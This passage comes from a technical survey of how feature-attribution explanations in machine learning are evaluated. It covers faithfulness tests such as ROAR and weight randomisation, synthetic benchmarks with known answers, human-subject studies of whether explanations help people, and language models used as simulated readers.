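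*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* chooses the feature ranking by directly optimising the insertion and deletion curves. This makes sense for finding which features to replace, under a stated rule, to change the output fastest. But a high score on the same curves is then not independent evidence that the ranking is a good explanation. The paper evaluates with two kinds of replacement because the result can depend on which one is used.

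### Removing features and retraining

ROAR ("remove and retrain"), introduced by Sara Hooker and colleagues in 2019, avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. The researcher removes the highest-scoring features from every case, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained with those features missing, a drop in accuracy is better evidence that they held useful information.

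Passing ROAR shows that the high-scoring features held information about the outcome that the remaining features could not replace. If the researcher removes only one feature from every case, the result is that feature's LOCO score. ROAR therefore tests the information in the data, and its result can be badly wrong about the model being explained.

Removing a feature and retraining can give a badly wrong measure of its importance, as the second bank in the repayment example shows. Its model, 1.9x₁, used income and ignored deposits, which had a correlation of 0.9 with income. A correct description of that model gives income all the importance. If the bank removes income and retrains, the new model is 1.9x₂, and its expected squared error is still 1.19, so the test gives income no importance.

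Removal can leave clues behind as well. If a method highlights the outline of a dog and the researcher blanks out those pixels, the blank area is shaped like a dog. The retrained network can learn to recognise that shape, so accuracy stays high, which makes a good explanation look bad. A later variant, ROAD ("remove and debias"), is designed to limit this leakage.

ROAR is now seen as more limited than a general measure of quality. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) say in *MCIR* that the results of deletion tests and ROAR depend on the replacement, retraining and evaluation protocol, and that researchers should distinguish these results from the quantity a method is meant to estimate. Their own score measures the information a feature carries about the model's output beyond what its closest correlated neighbours carry, as a share of the information in the whole group, so an exact copy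 of a neighbour scores zero. The score did best in experiments with planted near-copies, the case it was designed for, but comparisons on real data were mixed.

### Why a suppressor looks important

Removing a feature can lower accuracy even if the feature has no association with the outcome. On the day when the thermometer shows −1 and its error is 1, the model adds the two and correctly predicts 0. If a test replaces the error with its average, 0, the prediction becomes −1. The error carries no information about the weather, but the reading still contains it, and the model can no longer cancel it out.

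The same thing happens on average, whichever way the test removes the feature. The full model's expected squared error is 0, and these are the errors after removal:

| How the test removes the feature | Without x₁, the reading | Without x₂, the error |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with its average | 2 | 1 |
| Shuffle it | 4 | 2 |
| Leave it out and retrain | 1 | 0.5 |

Retraining doesn't help, because even the best possible model needs x₂ to correct the reading. Suppose there is also a third feature with a little independent information about the outcome, so that retraining the model without it raises the error by 0.09. In all three tests, removing x₂ does more damage than removing this feature. A method with the statistical association property must give x₂ a score of zero and rank it last, so the method would look unfaithful.

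Haufe and colleagues conclude that faithfulness tests share the limitations of the methods they are meant to evaluate, since neither accounts for how the data arose. This is a strong objection to using the tests as evidence that a highlighted feature is associated with a disease, but a weaker one to using them to study the model, because the predictions do get worse without x₂.

### Randomising the weights

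Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in 2018. The researcher explains a trained network's prediction, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and explains the same input again. If the two explanations look alike, the first shows little about what the network had learned. Haufe and colleagues cite this work among several studies that found explanations of image networks that resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sudden changes in brightness and requires no training.

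Passing this check shows only that the scores depend on the model's weights. Suppose a bug in the bank's software swaps the scores of income and savings. Randomising the weights would change both scores, so the software would pass even though its explanations are wrong. The check is therefore better for rejecting methods than for approving them.

A failure also needs careful interpretation. Some methods multiply each pixel's value by a weight, so a black pixel, with a value of 0, always scores zero. A bright object on a black background will then stand out in the explanations of both a trained network and a random one, and the two explanations may look alike mostly because the image is the same. If the score compares the image with an all-black baseline, those zeros are correct for both networks, because the black pixels are the same in the image and the baseline.

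### Planting a shortcut

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain a classifier that told horses from cars. The explanation highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one of the classes. This became a prominent example of an explanation exposing a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but may not elsewhere. But one success can't show whether LRP would have ignored the watermark if the classifier hadn't relied on it.

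Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran the missing comparison with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the pictures. In the first, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful shortcut. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one. The third had no watermarks.

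They then tested every network on all three versions to check that it had learned what it was supposed to. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the percentage chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing would score 50.

| Training pictures | Tested with the shortcut | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
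| Shortcut | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced watermarks | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first kind of network lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so it had relied on the watermark. The second kind did about equally well on all three versions.

The explanations hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tried five methods: Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP for neural networks, two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, which traces a network's activity back to the pixels. For all three kinds of network, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was there and about the average when it wasn't. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this relative importance, depending on the method, while whether the network had trained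 with the shortcut or with balanced watermarks explained 2 to 3 per cent. The shortcut raised the scores by a statistically significant amount, but far too little for a person looking at one picture to notice.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly follow salience, or how much a part of the picture stands out. In a second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, brightness was the shortcut. The AUROC of the networks that used it fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when brightness no longer predicted the class. Yet for every method except Deconvolution, the importance score for lightness followed the brightness of the test picture, whichever data the network had trained on.

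They also reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks did about as well, but for the SHAP variant and one variant of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of that area. A likely reason is that methods of this kind often use zero as a baseline, multiplying a slope by the pixel's distance from it. A bright watermark is far from zero under the usual coding but close to it under the reversed coding. The methods may therefore seem biased toward bright objects partly because they correctly measure importance relative to a black image, a comparison nobody intended.

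Some of the importance given to the watermark may also have been justified. The networks trained without watermarks fell from 89.8 to 84.7 when most of the test dogs had one, so the watermark affected their output too. But that doesn't explain why the methods could barely separate the networks that relied on the shortcut from those trained on balanced watermarks. A developer who saw the watermark highlighted could not have told which kind of network she had, but she could have found out by testing it on pictures with the watermark removed or redistributed.

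The experiment used one type of network and the methods' default settings, so other combinations may do better. Still, it raises doubts about benchmarks that plant an artificial lesion in a medical scan. If the lesion is brighter than the tissue around it, a method can find it without reflecting anything the network learned. Clark and colleagues want planted features to blend in with their surroundings.

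### An answer key based on the outcome

Synthetic data allow researchers to decide which features matter before they train a model. Wilming and colleagues used this to build a benchmark around the statistical association property. Each image had 8 × 8 pixels and combined three things:

- a signal that differed between the two classes and affected two patches, at the upper left and lower left
- a distractor, unrelated to the class, that affected two patches at the upper left and upper right
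- noise with correlations between pixels.

The answer key was the set of pixels that contained the signal, so highlighting the upper-right patch was wrong by definition. But a classifier could use that patch to subtract the distractor from the upper left, where the signal and distractor overlapped.

Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images each and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. When the signal was strong, the classifiers were almost perfect. The researchers then measured how well each method's scores separated the signal pixels from the rest, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. LIME, permutation importance and the closely related model reliance stayed around 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, while Pattern and three related methods came close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP gave the patch with only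 the distractor much more importance than the patch with only the signal.

The benchmark's design partly explains Pattern's success. Pattern scores a pixel by its covariance with the model's output, and the benchmark counts a pixel as correct if its covariance with the class isn't zero. With a good classifier, these two criteria almost coincide. The benchmark is good evidence that Pattern finds pixels associated with the class and LIME doesn't, but it can't show that LIME is wrong about the classifier, which does use the upper-right patch.

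The key also doesn't show which signal pixels a particular classifier uses. Wilming and colleagues allowed for this with a second measure, which penalises false alarms more heavily than missed pixels. The methods ranked similarly on both measures.

### An answer key based on the model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, chose the other key. They distinguish the features responsible for the outcome in the data from those that influence a model's prediction, and test explanations against the second. The right score for component j is

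gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with component j altered)

This key applies to the trained model, so it remains valid even if the model predicts badly.

They started from FunnyBirds, an existing collection of computer-drawn birds with six kinds of parts, such as beaks, wings and tails. The combination of parts determines a bird's class. Removing a part shows the background behind it, and the training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images are not strange to the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built three tests:

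- Images: 47,470 black-and-white silhouettes of birds from 47 classes, with a ResNet50 image network. The alteration removes one part.
- Time series: the distance from the bird's centre to each point on its outline, in sequences of up to 1,251 steps. The classifier is linear and uses features extracted by a method called MultiRocket. Here too, the alteration removes a part of the original bird.
- Tables: about 4 million rows with three features between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, and a small neural network. The alteration lowers one feature by a single step.

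The rule that labels the rows of the table is

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, were 0.89 for images, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables.

They compared nine methods, including two versions of T-SHAP, a form of SHAP for time series. In the table below, similarity is the overlap between a method's scores and the right ones, where 1 is a perfect match. AUC measures how well the scores distinguish relevant pixels or time steps from irrelevant ones, and random scores get 0.5.

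| Method | Images: similarity | Images: AUC | Time series: similarity | Time series: AUC | Tables: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | – | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | – | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.71 | – |
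| T-SHAP, windows | – | – | 0.42 | 0.49 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | – | 0.39 | 0.49 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.78 |

LIME has the lowest similarity on images but the highest AUC. It also did best on a third measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions. LIME and KernelSHAP score whole segments of an image, and the segmentation software separates the bird from the background. They are therefore good at finding the bird, which is enough for a high AUC, but less good at finding the parts that matter. Similarity also varies widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.43 for the three methods that average 0.38 on images.

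In the test on tables, the right answer for each feature is the change in the model's output when that feature is lowered by one step of 0.01. This is almost the same as the slope, which the gradient method measures, so the method scores 0.98, close to the best possible. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the results as evidence that current methods have significant limitations, since none does well in all three tests. The results for tables suggest instead that a method's score depends on how closely what it measures matches the definition of importance behind the right answer.

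Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP measure each feature's contribution relative to a baseline, here zero, so they can fail this test without making an error. Take the row (1, 0.5, 0.5) and the weighted sum in the rule by itself. The sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by one step changes almost nothing, and its share of the importance in the key is 1 per cent. But x₁ contributes 0.5 of the total change of 0.77 from the baseline, so its share is 65 per cent under both exact Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values. Their similarity to the key would be 0.36.

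The answer keys for images and time series measure the effect of removing one part at a time. If a bird's beak and tail are each enough to identify its class, removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so the right score for both is zero under these keys. A Shapley value would divide the credit between them and would be scored as less accurate.

KernelSHAP's 0.01 on time series looks more like a real failure. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it treated every time step as a separate feature and used a background reduced to a few typical cases. Comparing it with exact Shapley values for the same model and background, at least on short sequences, would show how much of the error came from estimating those values.

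### Checking what the trained model learned

A model may not follow the rule that generated its training data. In Hooker and Mentch's example, the outcome depended only on x₁, but their random forest's predictions varied with x₂ where data were scarce. A benchmark that used the rule as its answer key would count any nonzero score for x₂ as a mistake, even though that score would be right about the forest.

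High accuracy on data like the training data can't show which of two nearly identical features a model uses. The researcher has to construct cases where the features disagree. For example, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, a model that outputs x₁ predicts 1, while a model that outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2 predicts 0.

Clark and colleagues do this for a whole population with shifted test sets, which show that a network relied on the watermark but not how much the watermark mattered for each picture. To measure that, a researcher can run the network on the same picture with and without the watermark. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use this kind of comparison as the known right answer.

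Another option is to write the model by hand. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues mention earlier work by Guidotti that replaced trained classifiers with known rules. The researcher then knows exactly how the model computes its output. However, the researcher can test only methods that need just inputs and outputs, and learns little about the irregular functions that training tends to produce.

The FunnyBirds networks were trained on images that included birds with missing parts, so the test's altered images resemble their training data. But this training may make them handle missing parts differently from ordinary networks, so a method that explains them well could do worse on a network trained only on complete birds. Haufe and colleagues accept that no benchmark can cover every feature of real data, and consider benchmarks most useful for finding counterexamples that rule a method out for a particular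 purpose.

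## Do importance scores help people understand a model?

A loan officer may learn nothing from a bar chart of importance scores, even if the scores are exact and estimate the right quantity. Researchers who test explanations on people measure four different outcomes:

- Prediction: people can tell what the model will output. In the usual test, forward simulation, they see a new case and predict the model's output for it.
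- Error detection: people notice when the model is wrong.
- Joint decisions: people decide better with the model and its explanation than without them.
- Trust: people say that they trust the model, or they accept its advice more often.

An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose a model is correct for 80 per cent of borrowers, and a loan officer accepts 80 per cent of its correct predictions and half of its wrong ones. If she decides the opposite whenever she rejects a prediction, she is right 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 per cent of the time. If explanations then make the model more convincing, and she accepts 90 per cent of the correct predictions and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, she is right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 per cent of the time. Her trust has grown and her decisions have improved slightly, but she catches only 20 per cent of the model's errors instead of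 50. She would be right more often, 80 per cent of the time, if she accepted every prediction.

Being able to predict the model's output wouldn't solve her problem either, because to tell when a prediction is wrong, she needs to know something about the borrower that the model doesn't account for.

### Predicting the output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on people, using text and tabular data. They used both forward simulation and counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input with the model's output and then predict the output for an altered version of the input. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the model's output on tabular data, and a method based on typical examples helped in the counterfactual test. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations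 helped them.

Some of the apparent benefit in such tests may not come from the explanation's content. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people were correct 61.6 per cent of the time with SHAP scores and 54.8 per cent with random scores. Guessing should be correct about 50 per cent of the time, so comparing SHAP with guessing would overstate how much the SHAP scores helped.

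Neither experiment varied how correct the explanations were. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, with 200 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant looked at wavy curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or B. A heatmap over the curve marked the part that had supposedly mattered most. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback on the AI's answer, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Only the second 20 counted. Half of the curves belonged to each class.

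Baer and colleagues did not use a real AI. They drew each curve as a random walk of 200 points and added a peak for class A or a valley for class B, which was 30 points wide and randomly placed. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants couldn't find the added one by eye. Everyday knowledge couldn't help them either. A fully correct heatmap marked the added peak or valley, but participants still had to work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B.

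The researchers made the heatmaps less correct by shifting them sideways until only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the marked area covered the added peak or valley. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike, and each participant saw only one level of correctness.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
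| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

The 70 and 55 per cent groups scored close to chance on average. The 95 per cent intervals, calculated from the standard deviations, are about 51 to 58 for the 70 per cent group and 49 to 56 for the 55 per cent group. Both groups did significantly worse than the group with correct heatmaps. The comparison between the 100 and 85 per cent groups was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with both a 15-point loss and no loss.

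Baer and colleagues could rule out a further 10-point drop in accuracy, or two more errors in 20, between 70 and 55 per cent. They take this levelling off as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent. But people who guess are right half the time, so accuracy had little room to fall below 54.4 per cent, and a steady decline would also level off there.

Even correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others did no better than guessing. With heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 right. The poor results at 70 per cent are a little surprising, since those heatmaps still marked most of the peak or valley. Participants had also practised with shifted heatmaps, so they may never have learned the rule. The experiment can't show whether they failed to learn the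 rule or failed to apply it.

Some people predicted well without knowing the reason. Of the 23 people who did well with correct heatmaps, 12 could name the pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40 per cent in the group with 70 per cent correct heatmaps and 37 per cent in the group with 55 per cent correct heatmaps. Their ratings of their understanding correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

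Baer and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Every group saw some heatmap, so the experiment doesn't show whether the poor ones drew people's attention away from the right place or just didn't help. The rule was simple and concerned one short stretch of the curve, and real attribution methods may make errors very different from a sideways shift. An overlap of 85 per cent also can't be converted into a deletion-test score. Because the simulated AI always followed the true rule, a heatmap that correctly showed what the AI used also showed what mattered for the task. A real model can rely on a watermark, and a correct explanation would then point to the watermark and away from the true answer.

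### Noticing when the model is wrong

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The researchers showed people models that gave the same outputs but differed in the number of features and in whether people could see their workings. People were better at predicting the outputs of a clear model with few features. However, they were no better at following the model when this would have helped them, and seeing its workings made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers think that people had too much information to take in.

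The participants saw models they could read directly, not importance scores for an opaque model. There is less evidence about scores, and it isn't encouraging. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

Developers have a harder job than users who check single predictions, because they want to find faults they don't yet suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models that demonstrably relied on planted signals and tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. They tried feature attribution, concept-based explanations and rankings of the most influential training examples. None was effective, least of all when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred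 background. Feature attributions also indicated spurious signals in models that didn't depend on any.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a measure by which some explanations may be effective for this purpose. But a difference that a measure can detect across many explanations may be too faint for a developer to notice in a few, as it was in the experiment with watermarked cats and dogs.

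### Deciding together

Explanations can make people agree with a model whether or not it is right. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 people. Participants were more likely to accept a model's recommendation when it came with an explanation, even if the recommendation was wrong.

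Explanations may fail to help because they contain nothing a person can use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments to estimate how much anyone could have gained from the explanations. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they had to detect deceptive texts, but explanations hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, even ideal use of the explanations would have added little to the participants' own answers, because the explanations contained almost no information that the participants lacked. A better chart wouldn't fix this problem. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they miss.

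The type of explanation may matter too. An experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) suggests that feature-based explanations might not improve accuracy over other kinds of AI assistance, though counterfactual explanations possibly did. This came from a post hoc analysis, so it is more a reason to run another experiment than a result to rely on.

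The largest summary is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis in which AI agents search for experiments and extract the results. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI performed better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). Similarly, explanations raise the accuracy of the loan officer at the start of this section to 76 per cent, but the model alone would reach 80 per cent.

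Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from working with an AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is the most favorable result for explanations in this literature, but it is little evidence about importance scores. They included only generative AI, which excludes simple predictive models such as a loan model with a SHAP chart. They also compared different experiments with each other, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as the task. They call this analysis exploratory, and they don't report a similar association when the person and AI together are compared with whichever does better alone.

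Participants in most of these settings may also have too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) found ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task. The few participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment who learned to use the heatmaps got feedback on every practice curve. Feedback can be much slower in practice, and a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repaid.

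### Do readers take scores as causal advice?

A reader who sees that income has the highest score might conclude that earning more would prevent default. There is little evidence on whether people make this mistake.

*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports the most direct experiments, although they tested counterfactual explanations rather than importance scores. Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about an AI. Another learned that an AI had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also read explanations, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. The study considered nine factors, from an advanced degree to a penthouse flat.

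Participants rated each factor from 0 to 100 on how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, and on how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. Those who read explanations gave significantly stronger recommendations than both other groups, but their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of participants who saw only the prediction. So the explanations seem to have changed what participants thought Tom should do, but not how well they thought the factors predicted salary.

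A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same result. It also tested a warning that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations don't show what causes higher salaries. With the warning, recommendations fell to about the level of people who had seen no explanation. The warning is therefore worth including, but it may only have made people more cautious in general, since recommendations were lower for almost all the factors. A warning like this also doesn't help readers see that a degree is more likely than an office plant to raise Tom's salary.

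The evidence on importance scores is mostly observations and arguments. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what users want from explanations, some participants assumed that the scores in a bar chart were causal, and participants tended to use the scores to decide what to act on first. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that SHAP output is easy to misread this way because it sounds like a causal statement. In its example, a jobseeker's age group, "56+", raises the predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The age group causes the algorithm's assessment, but a caseworker may think it causes the unemployment.

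A larger experiment supports a more general version of this worry. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation and asked them to judge statements about what the explanation showed and statements about things it left open. Participants understood feature importance better than counterfactual explanations, but were also more likely to draw conclusions from it that it didn't support, and those who did so were overconfident. The models were a logistic regression and a decision tree that anyone could inspect, so faulty explanations can't account for the errors. The statements did not specifically test causal claims about the world.

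Some studies compare causal with non-causal explanations, but to answer other questions. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment by Celar and Byrne in which people saw either causal or counterfactual explanations of an AI's decisions, rated their helpfulness and made predictions of their own. The causal explanations described what led to the AI's output. According to *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), participants in a small pilot study preferred causal explanations to other kinds when they were presented as charts, but liked them least as text. These preferences don't show what participants believed after reading the explanations.

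In these studies, researchers never showed two groups of readers the same importance scores, told one group "income matters most for default" and the other "the model's output depends most on income", and asked both what a pay rise would do. That experiment would be cheap, and researchers would know the right answer if they used simulated data like the job-security example.

### Language models in place of readers

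Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model in place of human readers. They give it a description of the task and some examples with the explained model's predictions and explanations, then have it predict the explained model's output for new cases. If the explanations make the language model's predictions more accurate, they supposedly contain useful information.

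In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that the stand-in reader can predict a model's answers well without the explanations. They used models that classify texts, for example by the writer's emotion or a person's occupation, and chose test texts so that the model classified about half of them correctly. A stand-in that always gave the true answer would therefore agree with the model about 50 per cent of the time. On several datasets, stand-ins that had seen only the task description and the class names agreed with it more than 70 per cent of the time. They must have matched at least 40 per cent of its mistakes, probably because the same ambiguous texts mislead both.

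Adding explanations, including LIME scores, then produced small gains for three of the four language models and a loss for the fourth. The content of the explanations hardly seemed to matter. One method described the class "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "D.D.S." and "teeth", but both led to the same average agreement, 71.2 per cent, on a set of three occupations.

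An earlier remedy was to rename the classes Class_0, Class_1 and so on, so that the stand-in had to learn them from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this can fail. They tested an "explanation" that revealed only that Class_0 meant "surgeon", and it outperformed every other concept-based method even though it contained nothing about how the model recognises surgeons.

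Poché and colleagues allow that stand-ins may make some use of explanations. Gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where knowing the task helps less. The stand-ins were also fairly small, with up to 15 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. Larger ones may behave differently. The paper recommends unfamiliar tasks, more cases where the explained model errs, several different stand-ins, and a comparison with an explanation that only leaks the labels. Baer and colleagues had used abstract curves for a similar reason, to stop people from relying on what they already knew.

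Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a stand-in, GPT-5-mini, to compare importance scores with explanations that a model writes about itself. They asked three language models 1,204 pairs of questions in all, each pair about one short passage. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to the other, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The table gives the rise in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

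| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Highest-scoring word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Both | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

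The attributions came from a version of SHAP for text generators. Except in the fluent version, a fixed template turned them into statements saying, for example, that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence. Whole sentences helped much more than single words, and fluent prose helped very little.

The step-by-step reasoning did far better, but much of the information it supplied was about the passage, not the model. Hong and Roth also gave the stand-in one model's reasoning and asked it to predict the other models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised correct predictions about the other two by 18.2 points on average, about 90 per cent of the 20.3-point gain from those models' own reasoning. In one case the reasoning included a fact that any careful reader could have supplied, that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the stand-in then correctly predicted that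 the model would give no answer.

Comparing predictions with and without an explanation controls for the stand-in's prior knowledge, but not for what it learns about the task from the explanation. Hong and Roth did not test human readers, and they leave open how closely a stand-in's gains match people's.

### Useful or correct?

Many researchers hold that usefulness is the final test of an explanation. Explanations are for people, so a perfect faithfulness score is worth little if nobody can use the explanation. Baer and colleagues' results support this, since more than half of the people with fully correct heatmaps got fewer than 16 of the 20 curves right. Baer and colleagues also cite an image experiment by Colin and colleagues that found no clear link between correctness scores and how well people could predict a model.

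*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) takes the opposing view that an explanation may be readable and persuasive without matching how the model decided, and so give people unjustified confidence. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an extreme case built by Lakkaraju and Bastani, a model that made bail decisions using prohibited features such as race and gender. In a study with 41 participants, people were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw a misleading explanation than when they saw none. Kumar and colleagues report a study in which many of the participating data scientists misunderstood what SHAP represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

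These cases count against satisfaction and trust as tests. They count less against forward simulation, because a wrong explanation should lead people to wrong predictions, though it may not do so on ordinary cases. In the repayment example, the second bank's model uses only income, which has a correlation of 0.9 with deposits. A clerk who believes a false explanation that the model uses only deposits can still predict correctly for 86 per cent of borrowers whether the output will be above or below average. But she will wrongly expect the output to change when a borrower corrects the deposits on the form. An experiment would expose the false explanation only if it changed deposits and income separately.

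It therefore makes sense to check first that explanations are correct, against a stated target quantity, and then to test whether people can use the ones that pass. The correctness check needs no participants, and it can cover combinations of inputs that a person would rarely see in an experiment of 20 cases. This check is essential when someone will use the explanation to audit the model or to decide what to change on a form.

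Joint decisions are a partial exception. If a highlighted patch on a scan leads doctors to more accurate diagnoses in a randomised trial, a hospital has good reason to keep showing it, even if the network based its prediction on something else. The patch is then a useful hint about the patient, but the hospital shouldn't present it to a regulator as an explanation of how the network works.
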